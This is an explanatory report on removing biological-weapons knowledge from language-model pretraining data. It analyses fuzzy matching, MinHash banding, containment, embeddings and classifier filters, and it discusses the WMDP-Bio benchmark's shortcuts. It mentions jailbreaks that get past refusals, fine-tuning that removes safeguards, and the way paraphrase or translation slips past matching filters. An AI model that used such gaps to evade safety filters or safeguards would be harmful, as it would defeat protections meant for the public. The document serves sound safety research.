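# Removing hazardous knowledge from AI training data: the limits of fuzzy matching and classifier filters

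## What filtering a training corpus involves

Pretraining data filtering removes text on a dangerous subject from a language model's pretraining corpus, the very large body of writing, mostly from the web, that the model processes in the long first stage of its training. A language model is a program that predicts text, and it picks up most of its factual knowledge during this stage. Developers have long removed spam, duplicates and pornography from their corpora. Safety filtering also removes text containing knowledge that could help someone do serious harm, above all with biological weapons, in the hope that the finished model will lack that knowledge. Whether this works depends on how much of the relevant text a filter can find among hundreds of millions of documents, where some of it appears as paraphrases, translations or fragments, and on how much a model can still learn from what the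 filter misses.

### From web crawl to trained model

Commercial developers reveal little about how they build a training corpus. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains and studies open models, attributes this to competition and the risk of copyright suits. One of the fullest recent accounts is *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model's developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept fewer than one in twenty.

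| Step | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | nothing | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based cleaning | spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, garbled or repetitive text, pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Fuzzy deduplication | near-identical copies, such as pages that differ only in a header or footer | 9.8 billion |
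| Repeated-passage removal | long strings that recur, such as menus | 9.7 billion |

Before any of this, software has to extract readable text from the code of each page. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to build training sets, replacing the archive's ready-made text with a better extraction raised benchmark scores by at least 2.5 points. After the cleaning, the Olmo team sorted the remaining pages by topic and quality, then mixed them with academic papers, code and other sources into a final training set of 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team gave extra weight to science and technology and repeated the best-rated pages, in one example seven times, so a hazardous scientific document that a filter misses may reach the model more than once.

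The most thorough public experiment on safety filtering used a smaller corpus. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper that EleutherAI's article summarises, used 409,935,485 English documents from a deduplicated version of the DataComp-LM collection, or about 500 billion tokens. The documents average about 1,200 tokens each. A person checking one every minute, without sleep, would need about 780 years, so software has to make the decisions.

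In each round of training, the model takes in a batch of text and predicts each next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (or weights), the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on batches of about four million tokens, and the main corpus took 119,209 rounds. They then added a shorter stage on 50 billion tokens, half web pages and half academic and instructional text. One complete run took around five days on 128 processors.

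### Why developers want to filter

Most safeguards act on a model that already has the hazardous knowledge. Developers train it to refuse certain requests, or they use a second program to screen questions and answers. Users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past both. EleutherAI starts from the intuition that a jailbreak is of little use against a model that never learned the material.

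That argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, stress that nobody can recall weights after release. Even if a hosting site deletes its copy, others will have kept theirs. The developer can no longer monitor how people use the model or make them install a correction, and a user with modest skill can train the refusals away. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones in capability.

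An early objection to filtering, made by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *The WMDP Benchmark*, was that users could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. They preferred unlearning, which changes an already trained model so that it stops showing certain knowledge. But they had in mind a company that keeps its weights private and can repeat the unlearning after a customer has fine-tuned the model. Once the weights are public, the company can no longer do this, and the useful measure becomes how much data, computation or money someone needs to bring a filtered or unlearned model back to the level of an unfiltered one. EleutherAI does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but hopes it will make relearning too difficult for people who have little such data.

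Only a developer training a model from scratch can filter its training data, and correcting a mistake in the filtering means training again. O'Brien and colleagues had a $476,000 computing contract for their set of small models, while Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. At that cost, a developer will not train several versions to compare filters. A filtered model can also still use dangerous text that a user pastes into the prompt or a search tool retrieves.

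### Fingerprints, near-duplicates and classifiers

A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file or text to recognise it again. With an exact fingerprint, identical texts always produce the same code, and changing a single comma produces a different one. For example, a program can use the exact fingerprint of a web page with a rye bread recipe to find every verbatim copy in the corpus with very little computation, but it will miss a copy in which someone has corrected a spelling.

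Near-duplicate detection, or fuzzy matching, tolerates small changes such as a corrected spelling. It measures how much wording two texts share, usually estimated with MinHash, and treats pairs above a chosen threshold as duplicates. *Olmo 3* reports targeting pairs of academic papers with at least 75 per cent similarity. If two bakers describe the same loaf in different words, their pages may share only the list of ingredients, and the match fails.

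To build a classifier filter, a developer collects examples of documents that belong to the subject and documents that do not, and trains a small model to tell them apart. The model then scores every document in the corpus, and the developer removes those above a threshold. Because the filter doesn't compare documents against an original, it can identify the second baker's page as a bread recipe without access to the first baker's, but it may also remove a novel set in a bakery. Running even a small model over a whole corpus is slow, so a developer can first search for words on a blocklist, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and send only the documents with hits to the classifier.

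Fingerprints and fuzzy matching detect copies of known items, whereas a classifier detects text about a subject. Large pipelines already run deduplication, which is not a safety filter, though it can look like one. The *Olmo 3* pipeline keeps the most recently crawled page from each cluster of near-identical pages, so one copy of a dangerous page would remain even if a thousand were found. To remove the page altogether by matching, somebody must already have the text and put it on a list, which is feasible for a few hundred notorious documents but not for a whole field of knowledge.

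Recall is the share of hazardous documents that a filter catches, and precision is the share of the documents it removes that are hazardous. Suppose, for illustration, that one document in a thousand in a corpus of 410 million is hazardous, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It removes about 390,000 hazardous documents and 4.1 million harmless ones. Precision is only 9 per cent, but the developer loses only about 1 per cent of the corpus. About 20,000 hazardous documents remain.

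This is why a developer may reasonably accept poor precision in exchange for high recall, and why O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little. But most of the harmless text that a filter for dangerous biology removes is ordinary biology and medicine, which the developer wants the model to know.

### Removing a document, a fact or a capability

All of these tools act on documents, but a developer cares about what the finished model can do. Most of the difficulty lies in getting from changes in the documents to the intended changes in the model's abilities.

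The clearest definition of removal comes from research on deletion requests, such as those made under privacy law. This research calls the documents to be deleted the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "unlearning" should apply only where the altered model is indistinguishable, exactly or approximately, from one trained afresh on the retain set. Filtering out the forget set before training meets this standard automatically, because the model is trained only on the retain set. Filtering is hard to improve on for a known list of documents, but it guarantees nothing about documents outside the list.

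Removing a fact is harder, because deleting an encyclopedia page that says Paris is the capital of France leaves many other pages that say the same. Even if all of those were deleted, some of the remaining pages would still imply it. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a sentence that places the Eiffel Tower in the capital of France. Someone has to decide whether such sentences count as instances of the fact, because no matching algorithm can.

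A capability is even less closely tied to particular texts. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained without permission on worked mathematical solutions. It might lose the ability to repeat those solutions but keep the general reasoning skill it gained from them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly distinguishes observed information, which is present in the training data, from latent information, the patterns across the data that surface when the model produces something new. A filter deletes observed information, so it reduces a capability only to the extent that the capability depended on that information and the model cannot get it elsewhere. The weak link between texts and capabilities can also help the developer, because a model may learn almost nothing from the few documents that a filter misses.

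Filtering out hazardous biology is meant to remove a capability, so researchers speak of domains as well as document sets. The forget domain is the subject the model should not know, and the retain domain is everything it should still know. Where to draw the line between them is a policy decision. A rule against helping with weapons might cover only step-by-step instructions, or it might extend to much of the chemistry behind them. O'Brien and colleagues say they leave that problem aside. They take an existing test as their target, so in practice the test defines the forget domain.

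### WMDP-Bio and its shortcuts

That test is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. A public exam on how to make a biological weapon would itself be a manual, so Li and colleagues measured proxy knowledge, which is less dangerous but tends to accompany the dangerous kind. They sorted knowledge into three levels. Green is general science that a model should keep, red is the truly hazardous material, and yellow is in between. Every question covers yellow knowledge that leads up to red knowledge, is close to it or is a component of it.

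To build the benchmark, academics and technical consultants first worked out how an attacker might proceed, then wrote four-choice questions about the knowledge involved. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Two more specialists judged whether each biology and chemistry question revealed anything sensitive, and lawyers reviewed the set against American export controls. The whole benchmark, which covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, cost more than $200,000. Its biology part has 1,273 questions, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

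Li and colleagues checked whether the public questions were a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge by using 122 biology questions that they had withheld during the review as too sensitive to publish. They tested two models on both sets, before and after unlearning, and each model's accuracy was similar on the two sets. This is encouraging, but the check covered only two models and one unlearning method, and it measured only knowledge. Li and colleagues interpret the scores to mean that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan.

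The benchmark comes with a collection of 24,453 scientific papers on the proxy topics, and O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from it. The collection includes papers from which the experts drew the benchmark's questions, so the filter and the test share a source. A developer who filters for a hazard without such a well-matched set of examples should expect somewhat worse results.

The best-known weakness of WMDP-Bio is that a model can do well on it without knowing much biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They also gave three language models the four choices without the question, and the models picked the right one 50 to 55 per cent of the time. All three were right on the same 405 questions, nearly a third of the test. If their successes had been independent, the number would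 have been about 180, so much of the overlap must come from the way the questions are written or from something the models have in common.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models sometimes reconstruct the missing question from the choices and then answer it, which takes real knowledge, so answering without the question is not always cheating. But a score that mixes knowledge with test-taking skill is a poor measure of what a filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions and kept 868 as a "robust" set. They also made a second version of the test, with 1,076 questions, that never shows the model the choices together and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own.

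Their unfiltered model scored 53 per cent on the full test, only seven points above the longest-answer rule. It scored 43 per cent on the robust set and 36 per cent on the second version. Those two scores are only 18 and 11 points above chance, and any effect of filtering has to show within those margins. Larger open-weight models contain far more of this knowledge, and the four in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* score between 78 and 86 per cent on the full test.

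## What near-duplicate detection can match, in theory

What most matching tools can find depends on how much of the original wording remains after someone copies, edits, rewrites or translates a text. For the standard methods, anyone can calculate what is detectable before running a test.

### Exact hashes and shared runs of words

Developers compute exact fingerprints with a hash function. In *The Nordic Pile*, Öhman, Verlinden and colleagues (2023) used MD5, which produces 128-bit codes, on a corpus of Nordic and English text. Their program went through the documents one by one, recorded each new code, and dropped any document whose code was already recorded, so it never had to compare two documents directly. Fuzzy matching would also catch identical copies, and the *Olmo 3* team ran the exact step first only because it is much faster.

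A developer can remove trivial differences before computing the code so that they don't affect it. Öhman and colleagues standardised spaces and stripped out hidden characters. A program can also ignore punctuation, capitals and formatting. A moved comma then no longer changes the code, but a changed word still does.

N-gram overlap can match texts that are only partly identical. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters, and a program flags any document that shares at least one such run with a reference text. Developers mostly use this to keep exam questions out of training data. According to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as a match for GPT-3 and a run of 50 characters for GPT-4. One copied paragraph triggers such a rule, however long the page around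 it. But if every thirteenth word differs, the texts share no run of 13 words, and the 13-word rule misses the copy. Unrelated texts can also share a run by accident. Yang and colleagues show two different algebra questions that match because both offer the same list of true-or-false answers.

### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

In *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997), Broder set out the usual alternative to looking for one long shared run of text. A program collects every short run in a document, called a shingle, and treats the document as the set of its shingles. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of shingles they share divided by the number found in either.

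A bread recipe might say, "Mix the flour and water, then leave the dough to rest for an hour." This sentence has 14 words and therefore ten five-word shingles, from "mix the flour and water" to "to rest for an hour". The table compares it with three other sentences, first by five-word shingles and then by single words.

| Sentence compared with the original | Similarity, five-word shingles | Similarity, single words |
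|---|---|---|
| Mix the flour and water, then allow the dough to rest for an hour. | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Leave the flour and water to rest for an hour, then mix the dough. | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Combine the flour with the water and let the dough stand for sixty minutes. | 0 | 0.32 |

The first sentence differs from the original by one word, but that word is in five of the ten shingles. The two sentences share five of the 15 distinct shingles found in either, so their similarity is only one third. The second sentence uses exactly the same words as the original to give a different instruction. Comparing single words gives it a perfect score, which is why nobody relies on that method alone. The third sentence means the same as the original but shares no five-word shingle with it.

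Broder points out that short shingles ignore word order, while long ones are too sensitive to small changes. The textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* recommends making shingles long enough that any particular one is unlikely to appear in any particular document. For shingles made of characters rather than words, it suggests five characters for emails and nine for research articles. It also warns that the method measures similarity of text, not meaning. No shingle length changes that. With five-word shingles, the third sentence looks unrelated to the original, and with one-word shingles, it looks less similar to the original than the sentence with the wrong instruction does.

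Broder developed the method to clean up a web index. He and his colleagues applied it to more than 30 million pages gathered by the AltaVista search engine, and grouped pages that were at least 50 per cent similar. They found 3.6 million groups containing 12.3 million pages. More than half of the groups contained only identical copies, which are the easiest duplicates to detect.

### MinHash signatures

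A long page has thousands of shingles, and storing them all takes more space than the page itself. MinHash replaces them with a short list of numbers, called a signature, and a program can estimate the similarity of two pages by comparing their signatures.

The program uses a hash function to give every possible shingle an effectively random number. For each of two documents, it keeps only the smallest number among the document's shingles. These two numbers are equal exactly when the shingle with the smallest number in the two documents' combined set of shingles belongs to both documents. Every shingle in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the chance that the two numbers match is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared shingles divided by the number in the combined set.

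For the first pair of bread sentences, then, one hash function gives equal results one time in three. A developer can learn little from a single result, so the program repeats the comparison with many different functions and counts how often the results agree. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), which describes a large open web corpus from Hugging Face, used 112 functions on five-word shingles. For documents with a true similarity of 0.75, an estimate from 112 functions is typically off by about four percentage points. Broder thought 100 samples reasonable and 200 more than enough.

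### Banding and the probability of a match

Signatures make each comparison fast, but the number of pairs to compare is still enormous. *Finding Similar Items* gives the example of a million documents, which form half a trillion pairs. At a microsecond per pair, a computer would need almost six days to compare them all. At the same speed, comparing every pair among the 410 million documents in the corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered would take about 2,700 years.

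Banding avoids most of these comparisons. The program cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers, or rows. It then sorts documents into buckets, so that two documents land in the same bucket if all r numbers in a band are the same. Only documents that share a bucket count as a possible match. If two documents have similarity s, the probability that this happens follows in four steps:

1. The two signatures agree in any one row with probability s.
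2. They agree in all r rows of a particular band with probability s^r.
3. They differ somewhere in that band with probability 1 − s^r, and somewhere in every one of the b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
4. They agree completely in at least one band with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

Penedo and colleagues divided their 112 numbers into 14 bands of eight rows. For s = 0.75, the chance of agreement in one band is 0.75 to the eighth power, or about 0.10. The chance of failing in all 14 bands is 0.90 to the fourteenth power, or about 0.23, which leaves a 77 per cent chance of a match. The formula's graph is an S-shaped curve, and a developer can move its steep middle section by choosing b and r.

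In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes an earlier web corpus, the developers used 9,000 hash functions in 450 bands of 20. Öhman and colleagues used only ten functions in two bands, which makes five rows per band. The formula gives these chances of a match:

| Similarity s | 14 bands of 8 rows | 450 bands of 20 rows | 2 bands of 5 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.1% | under 0.001% | 0.5% |
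| 0.50 | 5% | 0.04% | 6% |
| 0.60 | 21% | 2% | 15% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% | 42% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | over 99.9% | 69% |

The larger signature makes the curve much steeper. This improves ordinary deduplication because fewer pairs are wrongly matched or missed, and Penedo and colleagues gave up the larger signature only to save computation and storage. For finding rewritten copies of a dangerous text, the steeper curve is worse below the threshold because it removes the one-in-five chance of catching a page with a similarity of 0.60.

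A pipeline can also miss pairs that exceed its stated similarity threshold. Öhman and colleagues declared two documents duplicates if their similarity exceeded 0.5, but they checked only the pairs that banding had already selected. By the formula, a pair just above 0.5 had about a 6 per cent chance of being selected. The *Olmo 3* pipeline also adds a second check, computing the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), candidates also had to pass a test based on the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. Such checks remove false matches but cannot recover pairs that banding has missed.

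### Edits, paraphrases, translations and excerpts

Suppose a program with 14 bands of eight rows compares other pages with a reference page about rye bread that has 1,000 different five-word shingles. Suppose also that the changed words in those pages are at least five words apart, so each one destroys five shingles.

| Page compared with the bread page | Similarity s | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
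| Copy with 10 words changed | 0.90 | over 99.9% |
| Copy with 50 words changed | 0.60 | 21% |
| Copy with 100 words changed | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| Copy with every fifth word changed | 0 | 0 |
| Full paraphrase that keeps 10 shingles | 0.005 | effectively 0 |
| Translation into Italian | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated 1,000-shingle page with a 100-shingle excerpt copied word for word | 0.05 | under one in a billion |

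Near-duplicate detection is designed for light edits and handles them well. A copy reaches the 0.75 mark when about 29 words in a thousand are different, and beyond that the chance of a match falls quickly. By the time one word in ten has changed, the program will almost certainly miss the copy, although any reader would recognise it at once. If every fifth word is changed, no five-word shingle survives, even though 80 per cent of the text remains in its original order.

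Changes lower the similarity this much only when they are scattered. If an editor rewrites only one paragraph, 50 changed words in a row change just 54 shingles, and the similarity stays at about 0.90. The formula therefore predicts that matching will work well on pages that website owners have updated, but poorly on pages that someone has reworded throughout.

A translation may keep quantities and a few names without keeping any five consecutive words. Öhman and colleagues did not compare documents in different languages, and they assumed this would matter little because near-duplicates are rarely in different languages. That is reasonable for removing repetition, but not for removing hazardous text, which is still hazardous when translated.

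A developer might try to catch these cases by loosening the settings. If the same 112 numbers are split into bands of one row each, a single agreement is enough for a match, and the program would select the page with the copied excerpt 99.8 per cent of the time. But it would also select 43 per cent of the pages that share just ten of the 1,000 shingles with the original. Many unrelated recipes will share that many, through stock phrases such as "leave to cool on a wire rack". A second check can find the copied excerpt and discard the other pages, though this takes more computation. But the paraphrase also shares only ten shingles with the original, so counting shared shingles cannot separate it from an unrelated recipe. If a page shares no shingles with the original, s is zero and the formula gives zero for every choice of b and r.

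Clustering sometimes extends the method's reach a little. Penedo and colleagues put two documents in the same group if both matched a third, even when they did not match each other. Broder observes that consecutive versions of a paper may be nearly the same while version 100 is very different from version 1. If the corpus contains the intermediate versions, a program can follow the chain from the first to the last, but a paraphrase written in one go has no intermediate versions to connect it to the original.

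### Containment and copied excerpts

Unlike the paraphrase, the excerpt in that table keeps all its wording. It fails because Jaccard similarity penalises differences in length, and the 100 shared shingles are divided by the 1,900 in the two pages together. *Asymmetric Minwise Hashing* (Shrivastava and Li, 2014) notes that this penalty makes little sense when looking for plagiarism, where the size of the other document is usually irrelevant. *LSH Ensemble* (Zhu, Nargesian and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a search for the pair "Ontario, Toronto". Jaccard similarity ranks a list of three provinces that includes only Ontario above a list of 12 places that includes both.

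Containment corrects this by dividing the number of shared shingles by the size of one chosen text instead of both. If the reference text is the copied passage itself, its containment in the page is 100 out of 100, or 1, however long the page is. If the reference is the whole bread page, containment is only 100 out of 1,000. A developer can't know in advance which passage people will copy, so they would have to cut each reference text into blocks. With blocks of 100 shingles, any excerpt of 100 consecutive shingles covers at least half of some block, so a threshold of 0.5 would catch it.

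Searching a large corpus by containment is harder than searching by Jaccard similarity. MinHash works because a randomly chosen hash function gives two sets the same value with probability equal to their Jaccard similarity. Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, proved that no such hashing scheme exists for the overlap coefficient, a close relative of containment that divides the size of the intersection by the size of the smaller set. The proof uses the sets {a}, {b} and {a, b}. The overlap coefficient of {a} and {a, b} is 1, so their hash values must always match. The same is true of {b} and {a, b}. The hash values of {a} and {b} would then always match too, but they should never match because the two sets have an overlap coefficient of 0.

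The ways around this all have drawbacks. In Broder's version, the stored sample has to grow with the length of the document. He also describes a way to cap its size, but then estimates become unreliable for very short texts inside much longer ones, which is the case that matters here. Shrivastava and Li instead add dummy elements to every stored set until all are as large as the largest, so that length no longer affects the ranking. Zhu and colleagues found that this can miss many matches when set sizes vary greatly, as they do on the web. If the longest page has 100,000 shingles, the padding reduces the similarity of a fully copied 100-shingle block to 0.001. With 256 hash functions, as Zhu and colleagues used, there is only about a 23 per cent chance that any value agrees.

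Their own method sorts the stored sets by size and converts the containment threshold into a separate Jaccard threshold for each size group. If t is the containment of a block of q shingles in a page of x shingles, the Jaccard similarity is

s = t / (x/q + 1 − t).

They use the largest size in each group as x, which avoids losing true matches in the conversion but lets in false ones. Suppose a developer looks for pages that contain at least half of a 100-shingle block, and one group includes pages of up to 2,000 shingles. The Jaccard threshold for the group is then 0.024, and a page of 1,000 shingles passes if it contains only 26 per cent of the block. A second check can remove such pages, so the false matches mainly add computation. The added computation is manageable. Zhu and colleagues searched 262 million sets of values from web tables in under three seconds per query.

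Verbatim excerpts can also be matched more directly. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it. Copies of the same passage therefore end up next to each other in the index. Öhman and colleagues report that this work removed every repeated passage longer than 50 tokens. The length of the surrounding page doesn't affect the match. But each changed word splits a copied passage in two, and the method finds nothing once all the remaining pieces are too short.

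### SimHash and embeddings

SimHash, which is based on Charikar's work, is another kind of fingerprint that changes only slightly when the text does. *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (Manku, Jain and Das Sarma, 2007) describes how Google used it. A program lists the features of a page, such as its words and phrases, gives each a weight, and hashes each to 64 bits. It keeps 64 counters, one for each bit position. For every feature, it adds the weight to a counter if the matching bit is one and subtracts the weight if the bit is zero. The fingerprint records only whether each total is positive or negative. A small edit changes only a few features, so it rarely changes the sign of a total.

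Charikar showed that for this type of fingerprint, the share of bits that differ is on average proportional to the angle between the two documents, drawn as arrows in a space with one dimension per feature. Manku and colleagues worked with eight billion pages and counted two pages as near-duplicates if at most three of the 64 bits differed. That corresponds to an angle of about eight degrees, which is a very strict standard. Two pages with nothing in common differ in 32 bits on average. If the features are five-word shingles, the page with the copied bread excerpt differs from its source in about 30 bits. A threshold loose enough to match that page to its source would also match it to a large share of the unrelated pages in the corpus.

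Embedding search is the first of these methods to compare meaning rather than wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and developers train the network to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A program then compares two texts by measuring the angle between their lists. The bread sentence about letting the dough stand for sixty minutes should get a list close to the original's, although the two sentences share no five-word shingle. Yang and colleagues explain that most embedding models give different embeddings to the same text in two languages, and that only models trained on several languages can match translations.

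However, two texts can be close in meaning without being versions of the same text. A faithful paraphrase of a rye bread recipe is close to the original, but so is another baker's recipe for a different rye loaf. Yang and colleagues give the example of a reworded question from an American history test, whose embedding was hard to tell apart from those of other questions on the subject. Loosening a similarity threshold to catch paraphrases that a strict one would miss also brings in harmless documents with similar meanings. If the threshold wrongly matched only one harmless document in a thousand, that would still be 410,000 documents in a corpus the size of O'Brien and colleagues'.

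Comparing embeddings can also miss an excerpt in a long page, because the page's embedding mostly reflects its main subject. A developer can split pages into passages first, but 500 billion tokens in 100-token passages would require five billion embeddings.

Yang and colleagues propose using embeddings only for a first selection. For each reference text, their program retrieves the most similar items in the training data, and a strong language model then checks whether each one rewords the reference. This can separate the paraphrase from the other rye loaf, which no distance threshold does reliably. It still misses any paraphrase that the first step doesn't retrieve. The method also requires giving the language model the full reference text, which matters a great deal when that text is dangerous.

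### The reference list

All these methods need a reference copy, or at least a code computed from one. Yang and colleagues, who look for leaked exam questions, have the complete exam to compare against. Deduplication does not need a separate list, because every document in the corpus serves as a reference for the others, but developers adjust it to produce better models. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 of their web snapshots together, they lost up to 90 per cent of the text in the oldest ones, and the text they kept was worse than the text they removed. They therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately, so a page that stayed online for years can appear in the corpus many times. The *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) pipeline, which builds a corpus of European Portuguese, keeps one copy from each group of duplicates and gives it a weight that rises with the size of the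 group, up to a cap. Training with these weights gives a widely copied page more influence, whatever it contains.

Near-duplicate detection can miss a hazardous text that nobody has listed, such as a doctoral thesis on a university server that the people who compiled the list never read. The thesis may have almost no similarity to any listed text, in which case shingles will not find it. Embeddings may place it near a listed text on the same subject, along with thousands of harmless papers, but a language model used to check whether it is a version of that text will correctly reject the match. Lowering the similarity threshold only adds texts that are less similar to those already on the list.

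A longer list would help, but a complete one would be a library of the most dangerous writing in the field, sorted and checked by experts. Li and colleagues withheld even some multiple-choice questions, and a collection of full source texts would be far more useful to an attacker. Its maintainers would have to protect it from theft, and sharing it with developers so they could filter their own corpora would create more places where it could leak.

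Distributing codes instead of texts reduces this risk but does not remove it. The codes contain no readable text, but anyone with the list and a copy of a public web archive could use them to identify the pages the experts had picked out. Methods that tolerate more changes to a text also need more of the original. An exact hash is enough to find an exact copy, and a MinHash signature is enough to find a lightly edited one, but the last step of Yang and colleagues' method requires the plain text.

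Unless the goal is to remove only a few notorious documents, reference texts are probably more useful for training a classifier than for matching. Matching against the papers used to build O'Brien and colleagues' filter would have found mainly copies of those papers, whereas a classifier trained on them can recognise papers that nobody has listed.

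## Tests of matching on rewritten and translated text

The best measurements of how matching handles paraphrase and translation come from work on decontamination and memorisation, two problems unrelated to weapons. Decontamination means keeping a public test's questions out of a model's training data so that the model cannot score well by remembering the answers. Memorisation is a model's ability to repeat passages from its training data, which developers study because it can expose private or copyrighted text.

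The results on detection apply fairly directly to hazardous text, because a developer would run the same programs over the same kind of corpus. Decontamination is, if anything, easier than filtering hazardous text, since the developer has a complete copy of the test. The results on what a model learns from text the filter misses apply less well. A test question is short and has one right answer, and researchers often train a model on the rewritten questions many times before testing it on the originals. A dangerous capability may depend on many long documents, each of which appears only a few times in training. Memorisation research also mainly measures whether a model retains wording, whereas a developer filtering for hazards cares whether it learns the content.

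### Detecting reworded test questions

Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite questions from three public tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), GSM-8K (mathematical word problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). In one GSM-8K problem about ducks, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day", which left the answer unchanged. If a check such as n-gram overlap still matched the new version to the original, the model rewrote the question again. The researchers also translated MMLU questions into Chinese, and HumanEval tasks from Python into five other programming languages.

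They then tried several detectors on 200 pairs of MMLU questions from three subjects. Half the pairs were random, and half consisted of a question and its rewritten version. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Detector | Algebra, reworded | Sociology, reworded | US history, reworded | Algebra, in Chinese | Sociology, in Chinese | US history, in Chinese |
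|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, English model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Embedding search, then a language model | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The zeros for n-gram overlap show that a rewrite can keep the original's meaning and still avoid a match. They don't show how often an ordinary paraphrase would do so by chance, because the rewriting program was built to discard versions that an n-gram check could match.

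The English embedding model found nearly all the reworded questions in two subjects and almost none of the translations. The multilingual model found the translations but scored 0.11 on reworded history questions, which means it found at most 12 per cent of them. Part of the problem is that no single threshold suits every subject. A threshold of 0.8 might work for algebra but would miss reworded sociology questions, and one of 0.4 would wrongly match many algebra questions to each other.

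Only the two-step method in the last row scored at least 0.94 on every test. It was also the only method that was reliable on programs. Embeddings from a code model scored 0.90 on reworded Python but 0.44 on the same tasks in C, while the two-step method scored at least 0.97 on every version.

These scores somewhat overstate how well all the detectors would work on a real corpus, because half the test pairs were true matches, whereas almost every document in a corpus is unrelated to any given reference text. The two-step method reduces false matches by limiting how many pairs the language model compares. For the 24,453 papers that Li and colleagues collected, checking the ten closest documents to each would take about 245,000 comparisons, which a large developer could easily run. But the search would find at most ten rewrites of any paper.

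### Restatements in real training data

Yang and colleagues also ran their method on unmodified public datasets. In a 16-gigabyte sample of RedPajama, a large open pretraining corpus, they found reworded versions of 14 of the 164 HumanEval tasks. A 4-gigabyte sample of The Stack, a collection of computer code, contained reworded versions of 31. One match for an MMLU question about the meat in a Reuben sandwich was a description of the sandwich followed by nearly the same question.

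Newer work suggests that such overlap is far more common than these counts implied. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched about 260 gigabytes of the training text for Olmo 3, including a random 1 per cent of the pretraining data. They computed embeddings for all of it, took candidates from the 0.1 per cent of text closest to each test question, and had a language model judge whether up to 100 candidates per question in each dataset were "semantic duplicates" of the question. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, and for 76 per cent of problems from the programming competition site CodeForces.

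They then took the pairs they had found and measured what share of them the usual decontamination methods would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13-gram overlap (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3 pipeline | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 pipeline | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| MinHash at 0.8 similarity, with 13-gram containment | 0.1% | 0% |
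| All methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The low figures partly reflect a broad definition. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, even when the example poses a more general task. Many of their pairs are probably not rewrites, since two programmers who each write a function to flatten a nested list will produce semantic duplicates without seeing each other's work. This makes the study more relevant to hazardous text, because a list of known documents cannot cover independent accounts of the same technique. The Olmo team had also decontaminated the data beforehand, which probably removed some of the easiest matches.

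Embedding similarity alone was not enough to identify duplicates, because 15 to 40 per cent of candidates with a similarity above 0.8 were not duplicates. Checking only the nearest candidate would have missed most duplicates, since that candidate was a duplicate for just 28 per cent of CodeForces problems. The language model that classified the pairs also made errors: on 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5 per cent of the non-duplicates and, in its worst category, missed 30 per cent of the true matches.

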